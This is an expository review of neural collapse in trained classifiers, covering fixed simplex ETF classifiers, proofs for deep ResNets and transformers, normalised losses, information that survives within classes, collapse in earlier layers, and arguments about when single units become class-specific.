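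If the classifier always ends up as a simplex ETF, there should be no need to train its weights. Zhu and colleagues fixed the weights as a simplex ETF and trained only the rest of the network. On MNIST and CIFAR10, the features collapsed just as much as with a trained classifier, and accuracy was the same. They also reduced the last hidden layer to as many units as there are classes, which for ResNet18 on CIFAR10 means 10 instead of the usual 512. Accuracy again did not drop. The narrower layer cut the number of parameters, and the memory they take up, by 20.70% in ResNet18 and 4.45% in ResNet50.

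In the fixed classifier, the researchers aligned the simplex with the first C units, so each class had its largest weight on a different unit. They could have chosen another orientation, because rotating the features and weights together does not change the objective.

### What the model leaves out

Because of this freedom to rotate, the model can't predict which units are active for which class. It also can't explain why some pictures collapse more readily than others, because it treats all pictures with the same label as interchangeable. It doesn't cover new pictures. Hong and Ling object that the model reduces the study of collapse to little more than a study of optimisation, with no connection between the inputs and their labels.

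They bring the data back into the analysis by studying small ReLU networks with classes of equal size and no biases. They penalise the final weights and the last-layer activations, but not the earlier weights. ReLU features can't be negative, so the collapsed class means form an orthogonal frame, which becomes a simplex ETF once centred.

A network with a single hidden layer may be unable to reach exact collapse, even with unlimited width. Exact collapse requires, for each class, a weighted sum of the input numbers that equals 1 on all training examples of that class and is zero or negative on all others. Whether such sums exist depends only on the data. They always exist if the training inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many numbers per input as there are training examples, but they don't exist if the classes can't be separated by flat boundaries. A CIFAR10 picture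 has 3,072 numbers and each class has 5,000 training pictures, so exact collapse would require an unlikely coincidence in the data.

Between these extremes, Hong and Ling found that collapse is easier when the examples of each class form a tight cluster. The unconstrained features model can't capture this dependence on the data. They also found that when the inputs are very noisy, a two-unit classifier can collapse its training data perfectly and still misclassify almost half of new examples.

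Adding a second hidden layer removes most of the restrictions. If the first layer is wide enough and has random weights, it makes the training examples linearly independent, provided the inputs all have the same length and no two lie along the same line. The required width grows slightly faster than the number of training examples, which is far more than practical networks use. The proof shows only that a collapsed optimum exists, not that training reaches it.

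### Proofs for deeper networks

Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, proved that gradient descent itself leads to NC1 in certain deep networks. Their assumptions are:

- The loss is the squared error, with weight decay on all layers.
- The first layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, and from the second layer on, no layer is wider than the one before.
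- The activation function is smooth and its slope never falls to zero, which rules out the ordinary ReLU.
- At least two linear layers, with no activation function, come at the end.
- The starting weights meet certain conditions, and the learning rate and weight decay are small enough.

Training then goes through two phases. In the first, the network quickly fits the labels. Its outputs become almost the same for all examples of a class, so any remaining differences in their features must lie in directions that the final layer ignores. In the second, weight decay gradually balances the last two layers, making W_Lᵀ W_L and W_(L−1) W_(L−1)ᵀ nearly equal, where W_L is the final layer's weight matrix and W_(L−1) is the second-to-last layer's. The second-to-last layer then produces almost nothing in the directions that the final layer ignores, so the differences within classes disappear.

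The length of the second phase is roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the weight decay, so weaker weight decay makes it longer. This may explain why the features in the 2020 experiments kept collapsing long after the training error had reached zero. But those networks had only one linear layer after the last ReLU, so the theorem does not cover them.

Jacot and colleagues need more assumptions for NC2 and NC3. The network must have many linear layers at the end, and training must either come close to a global optimum or remain stable at a large learning rate. The class means then become nearly orthogonal. In experiments with a fully connected network on MNIST and a ResNet20 on CIFAR10, adding linear layers made the class means more orthogonal, as predicted, but had little effect on NC1.

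*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) covers architectures closer to those in use. Its theorem applies to ResNets and transformers with LayerNorm, an operation that gives every feature vector the same length and makes its entries average to zero. The theorem assumes that classes are equally large and that identical inputs always have the same label. Under these assumptions, every global optimum is approximately collapsed for both cross-entropy and squared error, and the distance from perfect collapse shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√L, where L is now the number of blocks.

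The proof relies on each block adding a correction to its input, which lets a deep network move its features in many small steps. Suppose a network has to turn the number 1 into 2, and each block multiplies its input by 1 + x. A single block needs x = 1, which gives a squared weight of 1. Ten blocks need x ≈ 0.072 each, and their squared weights add up to only about 0.05. With a hundred blocks, the total is about 0.005. In a very deep network, weight decay therefore barely penalizes moving the features anywhere. Only the penalty on the final classifier still matters, and the training problem becomes a version of the unconstrained features model.

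This works if each block has one linear layer. If it has two, the multiplier in the example becomes 1 + x², and the squared weights add up to about 1.4 however many blocks there are. For such networks, the theorem requires the weight decay in every layer except the last to become weaker as the network gets deeper. Standard transformers and many ResNets have two layers per block and use a fixed weight decay. Súkeník and colleagues show that, with this setup, their result does not hold for every dataset. What the optimum looks like is still unknown.

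The theorem also does not show that training finds these optima, but the experiments are encouraging. Among networks of 2 to 34 blocks trained on MNIST, CIFAR10 and film reviews, the deeper ones generally collapsed more. Together, the proofs make it much more plausible that the simplified model gives the right shape for deep networks. They don't show which units correspond to which class, because the version of the model that Súkeník and colleagues arrive at still allows all of the many rotations that keep the average of each vector's entries at zero.

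### Free lengths and normalised losses

Networks often stop short of full collapse. In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the fact that ordinary cross-entropy does not fix the lengths of features and weights. If we double the features and halve the classifier's weights, the scores stay the same, but a penalty on those weights falls to a quarter. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by changing lengths, without improving the angles between classes. The argument is strongest when only the classifier has weight decay, because weight decay on all layers also limits the features, though indirectly.

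Penalising features, weights and biases separately, as in Zhu and colleagues' model, would solve the problem but requires tuning several penalties. Koromilas and colleagues instead rescale every feature vector and every weight vector to length one and remove the biases, so that only angles matter, as in an earlier loss called NormFace. They add two variants, NTCE and NONL. Ordinary cross-entropy compares each picture with the C class vectors, whereas NTCE compares the vector of the picture's class with all the pictures in the training batch. As a side effect, NTCE also pushes pictures away from the vector of their own class. NONL avoids this by leaving the pictures of that class out of the comparison. Koromilas and colleagues prove that all three losses have only collapsed optima in the unconstrained features model.

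The table shows test accuracy in per cent, except in the last column, which gives the effective rank of the class means on CIFAR100. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions over which the means spread evenly, and it would be 99 for a perfect simplex. ETF+DR is an earlier method that fixes the classifier as a simplex ETF.

| Loss | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet | Effective rank |
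|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.6 | 72.1 | 84.4 | 75.4 | 57.1 |
| ETF+DR | 94.4 | 72.1 | 84.5 | 75.4 | 94.8 |
| NormFace | 94.8 | 72.4 | 84.4 | 76.4 | 96.2 |
| NTCE | 94.7 | 72.9 | 84.7 | 76.7 | 99.0 |
| NONL | 94.9 | 73.6 | 84.9 | 76.5 | 99.0 |

On CIFAR10, ordinary cross-entropy scored 8.6 out of 9, so the large gap appears only with a hundred classes. Koromilas and colleagues also report that their losses needed less than 7.5% of the training iterations to match the final values of ordinary cross-entropy on four of five collapse measures. However, the new losses work best with large batches.

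The evidence for NC1 is weaker. It is the effective rank of the variation within each class, which on CIFAR100 fell from 96.4 with cross-entropy to 11.4 with NONL. Effective rank counts the directions in which pictures of a class differ, not how much they differ, so a class could shrink almost to a point without any change in its effective rank.

It is also unclear how much of the gain in accuracy comes from collapse. ETF+DR brought the class means close to a simplex on CIFAR100 but was no more accurate than cross-entropy. When reused on eight other datasets, the trained networks' features scored an average of 70.7 for NONL, 67.0 for cross-entropy and 54.6 for ETF+DR. Much of that difference must come from something other than the arrangement of the class means.

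## Where collapse is incomplete: differences within a class, new data and earlier layers

At the optimum of the unconstrained features model, the features contain no information about a picture except its label. Real networks only come close to this state, so the last-layer features of pictures in the same class still differ slightly. These differences could be noise or could reflect what is in the picture.

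### Recovering ten classes from five labels

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested this by merging the ten classes of CIFAR10 into five pairs (airplane and dog, automobile and frog, bird and horse, cat and ship, deer and truck) and training a ResNet18 on the five merged labels. The loss did not require the network to tell airplanes from dogs. By the usual measures of NC1 and NC2, the features collapsed to five points arranged as a simplex.

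Even so, two airplanes still had more similar features, on average, than an airplane and a dog. The difference was still visible after 1,000 epochs. To find out how much information it contained, Yang and colleagues tried to reconstruct the original classes:

1. For each merged label, they reduced the features of the training pictures to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together.
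2. They split the resulting points into two clusters, which gave ten clusters in all.
3. They trained a new linear classifier to predict a picture's cluster from its original features, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.
4. They tested this classifier on the ten original classes of the CIFAR10 test set, matching clusters to classes in whichever way gave the highest accuracy.

The accuracy was over 93%, about the same as for a ResNet18 trained on all ten classes. If the features had depended only on the merged label, no classifier could have exceeded 50%, because it would have given the same answer for airplanes and dogs.

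The procedure used some outside knowledge, because the researchers knew that each label covered two classes and needed the true classes to decide which cluster matched which class. But with two clusters per label, there are only 32 sensible ways to match them, and none would give 93% unless the clusters already followed the original classes closely.

The result also held when Yang and colleagues paired the classes at random and when they used a DenseNet. It did not hold for VGG, where the two classes under a label were mixed even early in training. They have no explanation for this. Learning rate and weight decay also affected how clearly the classes separated.

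How well the classes within a group separate also depends on how different they look. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR100's 20 official groups of five similar classes. Bicycles and motorcycles ended up mixed together but separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also mixed. When the researchers grouped the 100 classes at random, the classes within a group separated much better.

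They proved a related result for a small network with one hidden layer, trained on four clusters of random points that share two labels. After training, points from the same cluster have much more similar activations than points from different clusters with the same label. But the theorem requires the number of input dimensions to be far larger than the cube of the number of training examples. It also describes the network only early in training, so it doesn't explain why the differences last.

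### How small differences can carry information

The collapse measures compare the spread within a class with the distance between classes. To separate two kinds of picture within a class, a classifier needs the difference between them to be large compared with the random variation around it. The difference can be large enough even when the spread within the class is tiny, because the random variation can be tiny too.

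Suppose a layer has two units, and the network has learned two merged labels, "airplane or dog" and "cat or ship". The average activations are:

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 10 | 1.1 |
| Dog | 10 | 0.9 |
| Cat | 0 | 1.1 |
| Ship | 0 | 0.9 |

Unit 2 also varies randomly around these values, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The means of the two labels, (10, 1) and (0, 1), are 10 apart. The typical spread within a label is about 0.1, a hundredth of that distance. On a plot of all the features, each label would look like a single point.

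But the gap between airplanes and dogs on unit 2 is 0.2, ten times the standard deviation of the random variation. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a cut-off at 1.0 misclassifies only about one picture in three million. A linear classifier can use this gap by giving unit 2 a large weight.

NC1 would be exactly zero in this example, because the two labels have the same mean on unit 2 and NC1 ignores directions in which the means don't differ. A low NC1 therefore doesn't show that a layer has lost information about differences between pictures of the same class. That information is certain to be gone only if the pictures' features are identical.

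### Training pictures and new pictures

The standard measure of NC1 uses the pictures that the network was trained on. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) argue for treating collapse on new pictures as a separate question. They define two versions of it, each of which must hold for training sets of any size as training continues indefinitely. In strong test collapse, the features of every new picture converge to the point for its most probable class. In weak test collapse, they converge to one of the class points, possibly the wrong one.

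Strong test collapse is unrealistic, because it would mean that a network trained on only ten pictures had learned to classify new ones as well as possible. Weak test collapse is possible in principle. For example, extra layers added to a trained network could turn its decision into a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. But the decision could still be wrong, so weak collapse doesn't guarantee accuracy.

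Hui and colleagues trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five small image datasets until the training loss was close to zero. They divided the average squared distance between an image's features and its class mean by the average squared distance between the class means and the global mean. Unlike the usual NC1 measure, this ratio counts variation in every direction. It generally fell to a low value on training images, though not always close to zero, and stayed much higher on test images in every case.

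They also varied the number of CIFAR10 training pictures from 12,500 to 50,000. With more pictures, features varied less within classes on the test set but more on the training set. The increase on the training set may simply reflect when they stopped training, since they expect the variation on training pictures to reach zero eventually for any training set. They warn against concluding that tighter test features cause better accuracy, because a network that makes fewer errors is bound to have less noisy features.

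According to Yang and colleagues, Galanti, György and Hutter found in 2021 that collapse extends to test pictures and even to new classes. Hui and colleagues reply that this work does not meet their definition, which requires collapse at a fixed training set size. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as collapse, because variation on new pictures can shrink as the training set grows without disappearing at any fixed size.

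Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022) argue in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* that collapse cannot show whether a network generalises, because training features collapse even with random labels. They suggest that class separation in earlier layers may be a better guide.

### Reusing features for another task

Developers often use transfer learning, in which they train a network on one task and then adapt it to another. Hui and colleagues argue that full collapse on new pictures would make this much harder. Suppose a network learns to tell animals from objects, and each group contains five equally common classes. After full collapse, every picture would produce one of two feature vectors. A classifier that used these vectors to identify the ten classes could give at most two answers, so its accuracy could not exceed 20%.

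Real networks don't collapse fully on new pictures, so Hui and colleagues tested whether more collapse on the training set makes a network transfer less well to a new task. They trained one network to separate odd from even MNIST digits, and a ResNet18 to separate four kinds of object from four kinds of animal in CIFAR10. They saved copies at different points in training, then retrained each copy to recognise the individual digits or the eight individual classes. In both cases, the copies whose training features had collapsed more tended to reach lower accuracy on the new task.

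This is limited evidence that collapse itself does harm. The more collapsed copies had also trained for longer, which may have changed them in other ways. The final test set in the MNIST experiment had only 100 pictures, so a single picture changed the accuracy by a percentage point. Koromilas and colleagues' results are also evidence against such harm, since the features from their more collapsed NONL networks transferred better than those from networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy.

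Hui and colleagues note that transfer was much worse when they trained only a new final classifier and left the other layers unchanged. This seems to conflict with the 93% that Yang and colleagues reached with unchanged features. The two studies grouped classes differently, which may explain the difference. The animal label put cats and horses together, whereas most of Yang and colleagues' pairs combined classes that look very different, such as airplanes and dogs. Yang and colleagues' CIFAR100 experiment suggests that a network is more likely to mix similar classes.

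### Collapse in earlier layers

Layers before the last one also collapse to some extent. In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) measured this in a six-layer fully connected network, a VGG11 and a ResNet18, each trained on five image datasets. They applied the measures to every hidden layer of the fully connected network and every convolutional layer of the other two. For NC4, they counted how often choosing the class with the nearest mean in a layer gave a different answer from the whole network. The table shows the usual pattern.

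| Measure | Shallower layers | Deeper layers |
|---|---|---|
| NC1: spread within classes | Falls steadily from layer to layer | Levels off |
| NC2: equal lengths of centred means | Improves | Continues to improve somewhat |
| NC2: angles between centred means | Improves | Continues to improve clearly |
| NC4: disagreement with the network's answer | Falls steadily | Levels off, but later than NC1 |

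Pictures of the same class therefore move together mostly in the first layers, while the classes continue to move apart in later layers. On MNIST and SVHN, the nearest-mean rule already agreed with the network's answer in fairly shallow layers, but on CIFAR100 it did so only in the last layers. CIFAR100 was also an exception for NC1, as the spread within classes did not fall significantly during training. Parker and colleagues used only training pictures, so their results don't show how early in the network new pictures could be classified.

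Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, used a simpler measure, the share of a layer's total variance that lies within classes. They called a layer collapsed if this share was below about 0.2. In fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, they found a layer after which all layers were collapsed.

The threshold is much looser than the original idea of NC1. At a share of 0.2, the variance within classes is still a quarter of the variance between them, so the typical spread within a class is half the typical distance from a class mean to the global mean. Such a layer could still hold a lot of other information about the picture.

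Rangamani and colleagues also tested whether the collapsed layers needed training. In ten-layer fully connected networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST, they fixed the weights of the last four layers as simplex ETFs and trained only the first six. This did not reduce accuracy, but fixing earlier layers as well did, so training the early layers mattered most in these networks.

In a preliminary experiment, Hui and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 MNIST digits and tracked the order in which the layers collapsed. The last hidden layer collapsed earliest and most, followed by the middle one, and the first layer collapsed least. It is unclear whether the earlier layers would have collapsed completely with more training.

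### Similarities between classes during training

Input structure can also affect how classes are arranged relative to each other. Under NC2, the average features of cars should be no closer to those of trucks than to those of dogs. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) point out in *Structure Before Collapse* that this creates a puzzle for language models. A long passage almost never occurs twice in the training data, so each passage is followed by only one next word there. Collapse theory then predicts that the features depend only on that word, yet language models clearly learn which passages are similar in meaning.

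They studied this with small transformers trained on artificial languages. In the simplest language, each of 800 inputs consists of a unique number, a shade of a colour and a variant of a shape, such as "768, dark red, small circle". The correct answer is the basic colour and shape, here "red circle". Two colours and four shapes give eight possible answers, each with its own label. The labels don't indicate that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star.

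The researchers computed the dot product between the last-layer features of every pair of inputs and compared the results with two patterns. In the semantic pattern, the similarity of two inputs is the number of attributes they share (2, 1 or 0). In the label pattern, it is 1 if they have the same label and 0 otherwise. Early in training, the features matched the semantic pattern closely, with a correlation near 1 in some models. As training continued, this match weakened and the match with the label pattern strengthened. The largest models showed both effects most clearly.

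The correlation with the semantic pattern can mislead because that pattern overlaps with the one expected under full collapse. For eight equally common labels, the correlation between the two patterns is about 0.71, so even perfectly collapsed features would appear to have a strong semantic structure. The researchers therefore also examined pairs of inputs with different labels separately. In these pairs, the similarity between inputs with a shared attribute again rose early and weakened later, so the overlap does not explain the early structure.

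The researchers explain the sequence with a simpler model that adds up one vector for each part of the input and scales the sum to length one. Changing the vector for "red" affects all 400 red inputs, but changing the vector for a unique number affects only one. The first steps of training therefore tend to move all red inputs in a similar direction. Later, the unique numbers allow training to adjust each input separately, and the arrangement with the lowest loss is a simplex. They proved that the first step favours the semantic pattern and that the simplex is the global optimum, but they assumed that training reaches it.

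Yang and colleagues saw a similar sequence in images. When they randomly split each CIFAR10 class into two labels, the features first formed ten clusters, one for each original class, and later began to split towards twenty. At the end of training, the pairs of labels from the same original class were still visible.

The semantic structure sometimes persisted in the artificial languages too. In a language with nested phrases and 16 labels, it remained faintly visible after 10,000 epochs, most clearly in models with 8 or 16 units in the last layer. A simplex with 16 corners needs 15 dimensions, so the 8-unit models could not form one. In the colour and shape language, earlier layers could retain the semantic structure while the last layer became more collapsed.

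The networks in these experiments reached the late stage by training on a small dataset thousands of times. Large language models usually see mostly new text during training, so they may never reach that stage, though the researchers leave this question open.

### What a unit's average can hide

A unit can separate classes well on average and still respond to other differences between pictures. Suppose unit 1 in the earlier example had activation 10.1 for airplanes and 9.9 for dogs, instead of 10 for both. Its average would still be 10 for "airplane or dog" and 0 for "cat or ship", so it would look like a unit for "airplane or dog". But if its random variation were small enough, its exact value would also show which of the two the picture contained.

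Unit 2 is the opposite case. Its average is the same for both labels, so comparing class averages would make it look useless. Yet in the original example it is the only unit that distinguishes airplanes from dogs.

The experiments with merged labels measured the features as a whole, so they don't show whether the remaining information lies in single units or in combinations of them. Finding out requires comparing a unit's responses to different pictures from the same class. Ideally the comparison would include test pictures, since they vary more within a class than the training pictures do.

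## What neural collapse implies about single units

If collapse is exact, all images of a class have the same last-layer features, so each unit has one activation per class. The number of classes a unit responds to is then the number for which this activation is not zero. NC1 to NC4 don't determine that number, because it depends on whether features can be negative and where the class means lie relative to zero, and the definition of neural collapse specifies neither.

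### Rotations and shifts

If a collapsed layer has features h, final weights W and biases b, we can replace every h with Oh and W with WOᵀ, for any rotation matrix O, and all four properties still hold. Pictures with identical features still have identical features (NC1), NC2 allows any rotation of the class means, each class's weights rotate with its centred mean (NC3), and the distances between features and class means don't change (NC4). The scores also stay the same, because the new weights undo the rotation.

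The units' responses, however, can change completely. Suppose two classes have the means (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each unit responds to only one class. Rotating both means by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Now both units respond to both classes, and unit 2 has the same value for both, so it can't distinguish them. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2023), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, note that this freedom to rotate gives the unconstrained features model infinitely many optimal solutions.

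Adding the same vector v to all features also preserves the four properties, as long as the biases change by −Wv to compensate. Papyan and colleagues measured class means after centring, which removes any such shift. But a ReLU unit is active only when its output is above zero, so a shift can change how many classes activate it.

In *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026) study the unconstrained features model with squared-error loss. They prove that if the targets are rotated so that the output units no longer stand for single classes, the optimal final weights and biases rotate too, but the optimal features stay unchanged. This goes against the idea that hidden units line up with single classes because the output units do.

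### A collapsed layer with no class-specific units

A layer that ends in a ReLU can't produce negative features, which rules out many rotations. In *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the example of two classes with means (1, 0) and (0, 1). The only way to rotate or reflect this pair without creating negative values is to swap the two units.

Non-negative features are not enough in general, though. Here is a layer with three units and four classes:

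| Class | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Centred class mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 2 | 2 | (1, 1, 1) |
| Car | 2 | 0 | 0 | (1, −1, −1) |
| Tree | 0 | 2 | 0 | (−1, 1, −1) |
| Ship | 0 | 0 | 2 | (−1, −1, 1) |

The global mean is (1, 1, 1). Each centred mean has length √3, and the dot product of any two is −1, so the cosine between them is −1/3. This equals −1/(C − 1) for C = 4 classes, so the centred means form a simplex ETF. If every picture has features exactly equal to its class mean, NC1 holds as well.

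In the final classifier, the weights for each class are a quarter of that class's centred mean, and the bias is −1/2 for cat and 1/2 for the other classes. The correct class then always scores 1 and the others score 0. All four properties of neural collapse hold exactly.

Yet every unit is active for two classes. Unit 1 is active for cats and cars, unit 2 for cats and trees, and unit 3 for cats and ships. A lack of units does not explain this, because we could add any number of idle units without changing anything else.

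### An argument for class-specific units

Each unit must be specific to one class if three premises hold for the training pictures:

1. No feature is negative.
2. The features of every picture equal its class mean.
3. The uncentred class means are orthogonal, so μ_c·μ_d = 0 for any two different classes c and d.

The activation of unit j on class c is written μ_cj. By premise 3, for any two classes c and d, the products μ_cj μ_dj sum to zero over all units. By premise 1, none of these products is negative, so each must be zero. Each unit is therefore inactive on at least one of the two classes, so no unit can be active on more than one class.

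The layer with four classes does not satisfy premise 3, since the dot product of the cat and car means is 4. The rotated pair (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) satisfies premise 3 but not premise 1. Multiplying the two vectors unit by unit gives −0.5 for unit 1 and 0.5 for unit 2, which sum to zero even though neither is zero.

Premise 2 matters less, because each unit would be active on at most one class even without it. The value μ_cj would then be the average activation of unit j over the pictures of class c, and non-negative numbers can only average zero if they are all zero. Premise 2 adds that a unit responds equally strongly to every picture of its class.

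### How many units each class gets

In this argument, each class has its own group of units, but the groups can be any size, so the argument does not establish a one-to-one correspondence between units and classes. With 512 units and 10 classes, each class could have about 51 units, or one class could have 503 and the others one each. Some units could also belong to no class.

The premises force a one-to-one correspondence between units and classes only when the layer has exactly as many units as classes and no class mean is zero. Each class then needs at least one unit of its own, which uses up all the units.

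Larger groups also make each unit less important. If a class spreads its activation evenly over 51 units, each supplies 1/51 of the weighted sum behind the class's score. Setting one to zero lowers that sum by about 2%, so the network would usually still recognise the class.

In a real network, class means are at best nearly orthogonal. Suppose two class means, scaled to length one, have cosine ε. Each unit has one activation in each scaled mean, and the products of these pairs add up to ε. No product is negative, so none can exceed ε, and no unit's activation can exceed √ε in both means. If ε is 0.01, for example, the limit is 0.1.

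Whether a scaled activation of 0.1 is small depends on how many units represent the class. If only one unit represents it, that unit's scaled activation is 1, so 0.1 is weak by comparison. If 51 units represent it equally, each has a scaled activation of 1/√51, about 0.14, so 0.1 is fairly strong.

But few units can come close to the limit, because their products must add up to no more than 0.01. At most two units could have an activation of 0.07 or more, half the typical value, for both classes in a pair. Ten classes make 45 pairs, so up to 90 units could respond noticeably to more than one class.

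### Why class means might be orthogonal

The usual measures of collapse use centred means, so they can't distinguish orthogonal class means from those in the four-class example. But there is reason to expect orthogonal means when features are non-negative and training penalises their length.

Suppose that C classes satisfy NC1 and NC2, with centred means of length ℓ and a global mean of length g. The squared lengths of the uncentred class means add up to C(ℓ² + g²). If the final biases are not penalised, they can compensate for any shift of the features without adding to the loss. The best shift is then the one with the smallest g, because it keeps the features shortest.

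To find the smallest possible g, add up the products μ_c·μ_d for all ordered pairs of different classes. The result is

C(C − 1)g² − Cℓ².

With non-negative features, this sum can't be negative, so g must be at least ℓ/√(C − 1). It reaches this limit only if every product is zero, which makes the class means orthogonal.

In the example with four classes, ℓ² and g² are both 3, so the squared lengths of the class means add up to 24. If the layer had a fourth unit, the means could be (2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2). The centred means would have the same lengths and angles as before, but g² would be only 1 and the squared lengths of the class means would add up to 16. A penalty on feature length would therefore favour this arrangement, in which each unit is active for only one class.

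The calculation also gives a test for whether class means are orthogonal. If a layer has non-negative features and satisfies NC2, its class means are orthogonal exactly when the global mean is 1/√(C − 1) times as long as a centred class mean. For ten classes, the ratio is one third.

If features can be negative, the biases become important. Massion and colleagues use an earlier theorem about the squared-error loss to show how. With K equally large classes of n pictures, let

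c = K√(nλ_Wλ_H),

where λ_W and λ_H are the penalties on weights and features and c is less than 1. If the penalty on the biases, λ_b, is no greater than c/(1 − c), the uncentred class means form a simplex ETF around zero. As λ_b increases beyond this value, they gradually shift towards an orthogonal frame.

This happens because the targets average 1/K for each output. Without a penalty on the biases, the biases supply this average and the features can be centred on zero. If a strong penalty keeps the biases near zero, the features have to supply the average instead.

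With ten classes of 5,000 pictures each and penalties of 0.0005 on weights and features, c is about 0.35 and the threshold for λ_b is about 0.55. The cosine between class means is −0.11 when λ_b is 0.0005, as in a simplex ETF. It rises to about −0.06 when λ_b is 1 and −0.005 when λ_b is 10.

With a small bias penalty and no ReLU, the class means would form a simplex around zero, so they would not be orthogonal. A ReLU makes this simplex impossible because non-negative outputs cannot have negative cosines. Non-negativity is therefore the main reason to expect orthogonal means in ordinary networks.

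### Orthogonal means with cross-entropy

The argument from length assumes NC1 and NC2. In *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model*, Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024) prove their results without this assumption, for the unconstrained features model with cross-entropy, non-negative features, no biases and at least as many units as classes. At every optimum of this model, all pictures of a class have the same features and the class means are orthogonal. If the classes are equally large, the means also have the same length, so they form an orthogonal frame.

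If class sizes differ, the means remain orthogonal but have different lengths. The mean of a very small class can even be zero. With N training pictures in total, this happens to a class of n_k pictures if

(N/√n_k)√(λ_Wλ_H) ≥ √((K − 1)/K).

For example, if ten classes have 10,000 pictures in total and the penalties on weights and features are 0.001, any class with 111 or fewer pictures would have no active units.

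Dang and colleagues' formula for the final weights shows that a class-specific unit still affects the scores of all classes. With ten equally large classes, activating a unit that responds only to cats raises the cat score and lowers each of the other nine scores by one ninth as much.

### Orthogonal means with a contrastive loss

Kini, Vakilian and colleagues (2023), in *Symmetric Neural-Collapse Representations with Supervised Contrastive Loss*, found the same arrangement with the supervised contrastive loss, which compares pictures with each other instead of using a final classifier. It scales all features to length one, and is lower when dot products are large between features of the same class and small between features of different classes.

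Without a ReLU, the dot product of two such features can be as low as −1, but three classes can't all have opposite features, so the optimum is a compromise. With non-negative features, the lowest possible dot product is 0, and all pairs of classes can reach it at once if there are at least as many units as classes. Kini and colleagues prove that, whatever the class sizes, the loss is lowest only if all pictures of a class have the same features and different classes have orthogonal ones.

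They tested the theorem by training ResNet-18 networks on MNIST and CIFAR10 and ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR100 and Tiny ImageNet. The largest classes had 1, 10 or 100 times as many images as the smallest. With a ReLU on the last features, the class means approached an orthogonal frame in every case, and the variation within classes became negligible. These layers therefore come close to meeting all three premises.

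The result depends on how training groups pictures into batches, because the loss only compares pictures within the same batch. If two pictures never share a batch, the loss allows classes to share units. When Kini and colleagues trained on CIFAR10 with fixed batches of 128, the class means did not reach an orthogonal frame. Reshuffling the batches brought them closer, and adding the same ten pictures, one per class, to every batch worked best.

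They also checked whether the ReLU lowers accuracy. A ResNet-18 trained on the balanced version of CIFAR100 reached 72.32% accuracy with the ReLU and 72.17% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. For this comparison, they placed two extra layers between the network and the ReLU and measured accuracy on the features before those layers. The result therefore shows that the ReLU did not harm training, but it does not show that the orthogonal features classify equally well.

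### How units become specific during training

These theorems describe optimal solutions, not how training reaches them. In *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) analyze training in a network with one hidden ReLU layer and no biases. They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, starting from very small weights. They assume that any two inputs have a positive dot product if they belong to the same class and a negative one if they don't.

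With more than two classes, training goes through two phases:

1. While the weights are still small, the incoming weights of each unit turn towards the average input of one class. After some time, each unit is active on every training example of that class and on no others.
2. The units of different classes no longer affect each other's training. Within each class, the features become multiples of a single vector.

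This is the most direct result about single units because it shows that each unit corresponds to exactly one class. It doesn't require features to equal their class mean, since features of the same class can still differ in length. The initial weights determine which class each unit corresponds to, so some classes can have more units than others.

The proof for three or more classes comes close to assuming the outcome, though, because it requires every unit to start out favouring one class. With ten classes, the cosine between a unit's outgoing weights and the ideal direction for its class must be at least 0.94.

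For ten classes and inputs of equal length, the theorem also requires any two inputs of the same class to have a cosine similarity above about 0.73. Min and colleagues believe their theorem holds without this condition, which they attribute to the limits of their proof. With two classes, the requirements are much weaker, and random starting weights usually meet them.

In one experiment, such a network was trained on the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 2, which, once centred, roughly satisfy the main assumption about dot products. The units lined up with single digits, and three directions described the features almost perfectly. But classifying three digits is a much simpler task than classifying CIFAR100 or ImageNet images.

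### Negative features and incomplete collapse

The argument requires non-negative features, which not every classifier has. Many convolutional networks apply a ReLU and then average over positions, which keeps the features non-negative. But transformers often apply LayerNorm just before the final classifier. If LayerNorm makes the entries of each feature vector average to zero, some of them must be negative unless all are zero. Jacot and colleagues also prove that class means are nearly orthogonal, but for networks that end in several linear layers. The features in these networks can be negative, so the result implies nothing about single units.

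Incomplete collapse is a more general limitation. In practice, the measures of collapse level off above zero. One reason, according to Tirer and colleagues, is that a deep layer can't freely rearrange features that are far from collapsed when they arrive from the previous layer. They also note that measures of variation within classes commonly level off at lower values than measures of NC2. This is a problem for the argument, because it relies more on the angles between class means than on tight clusters.

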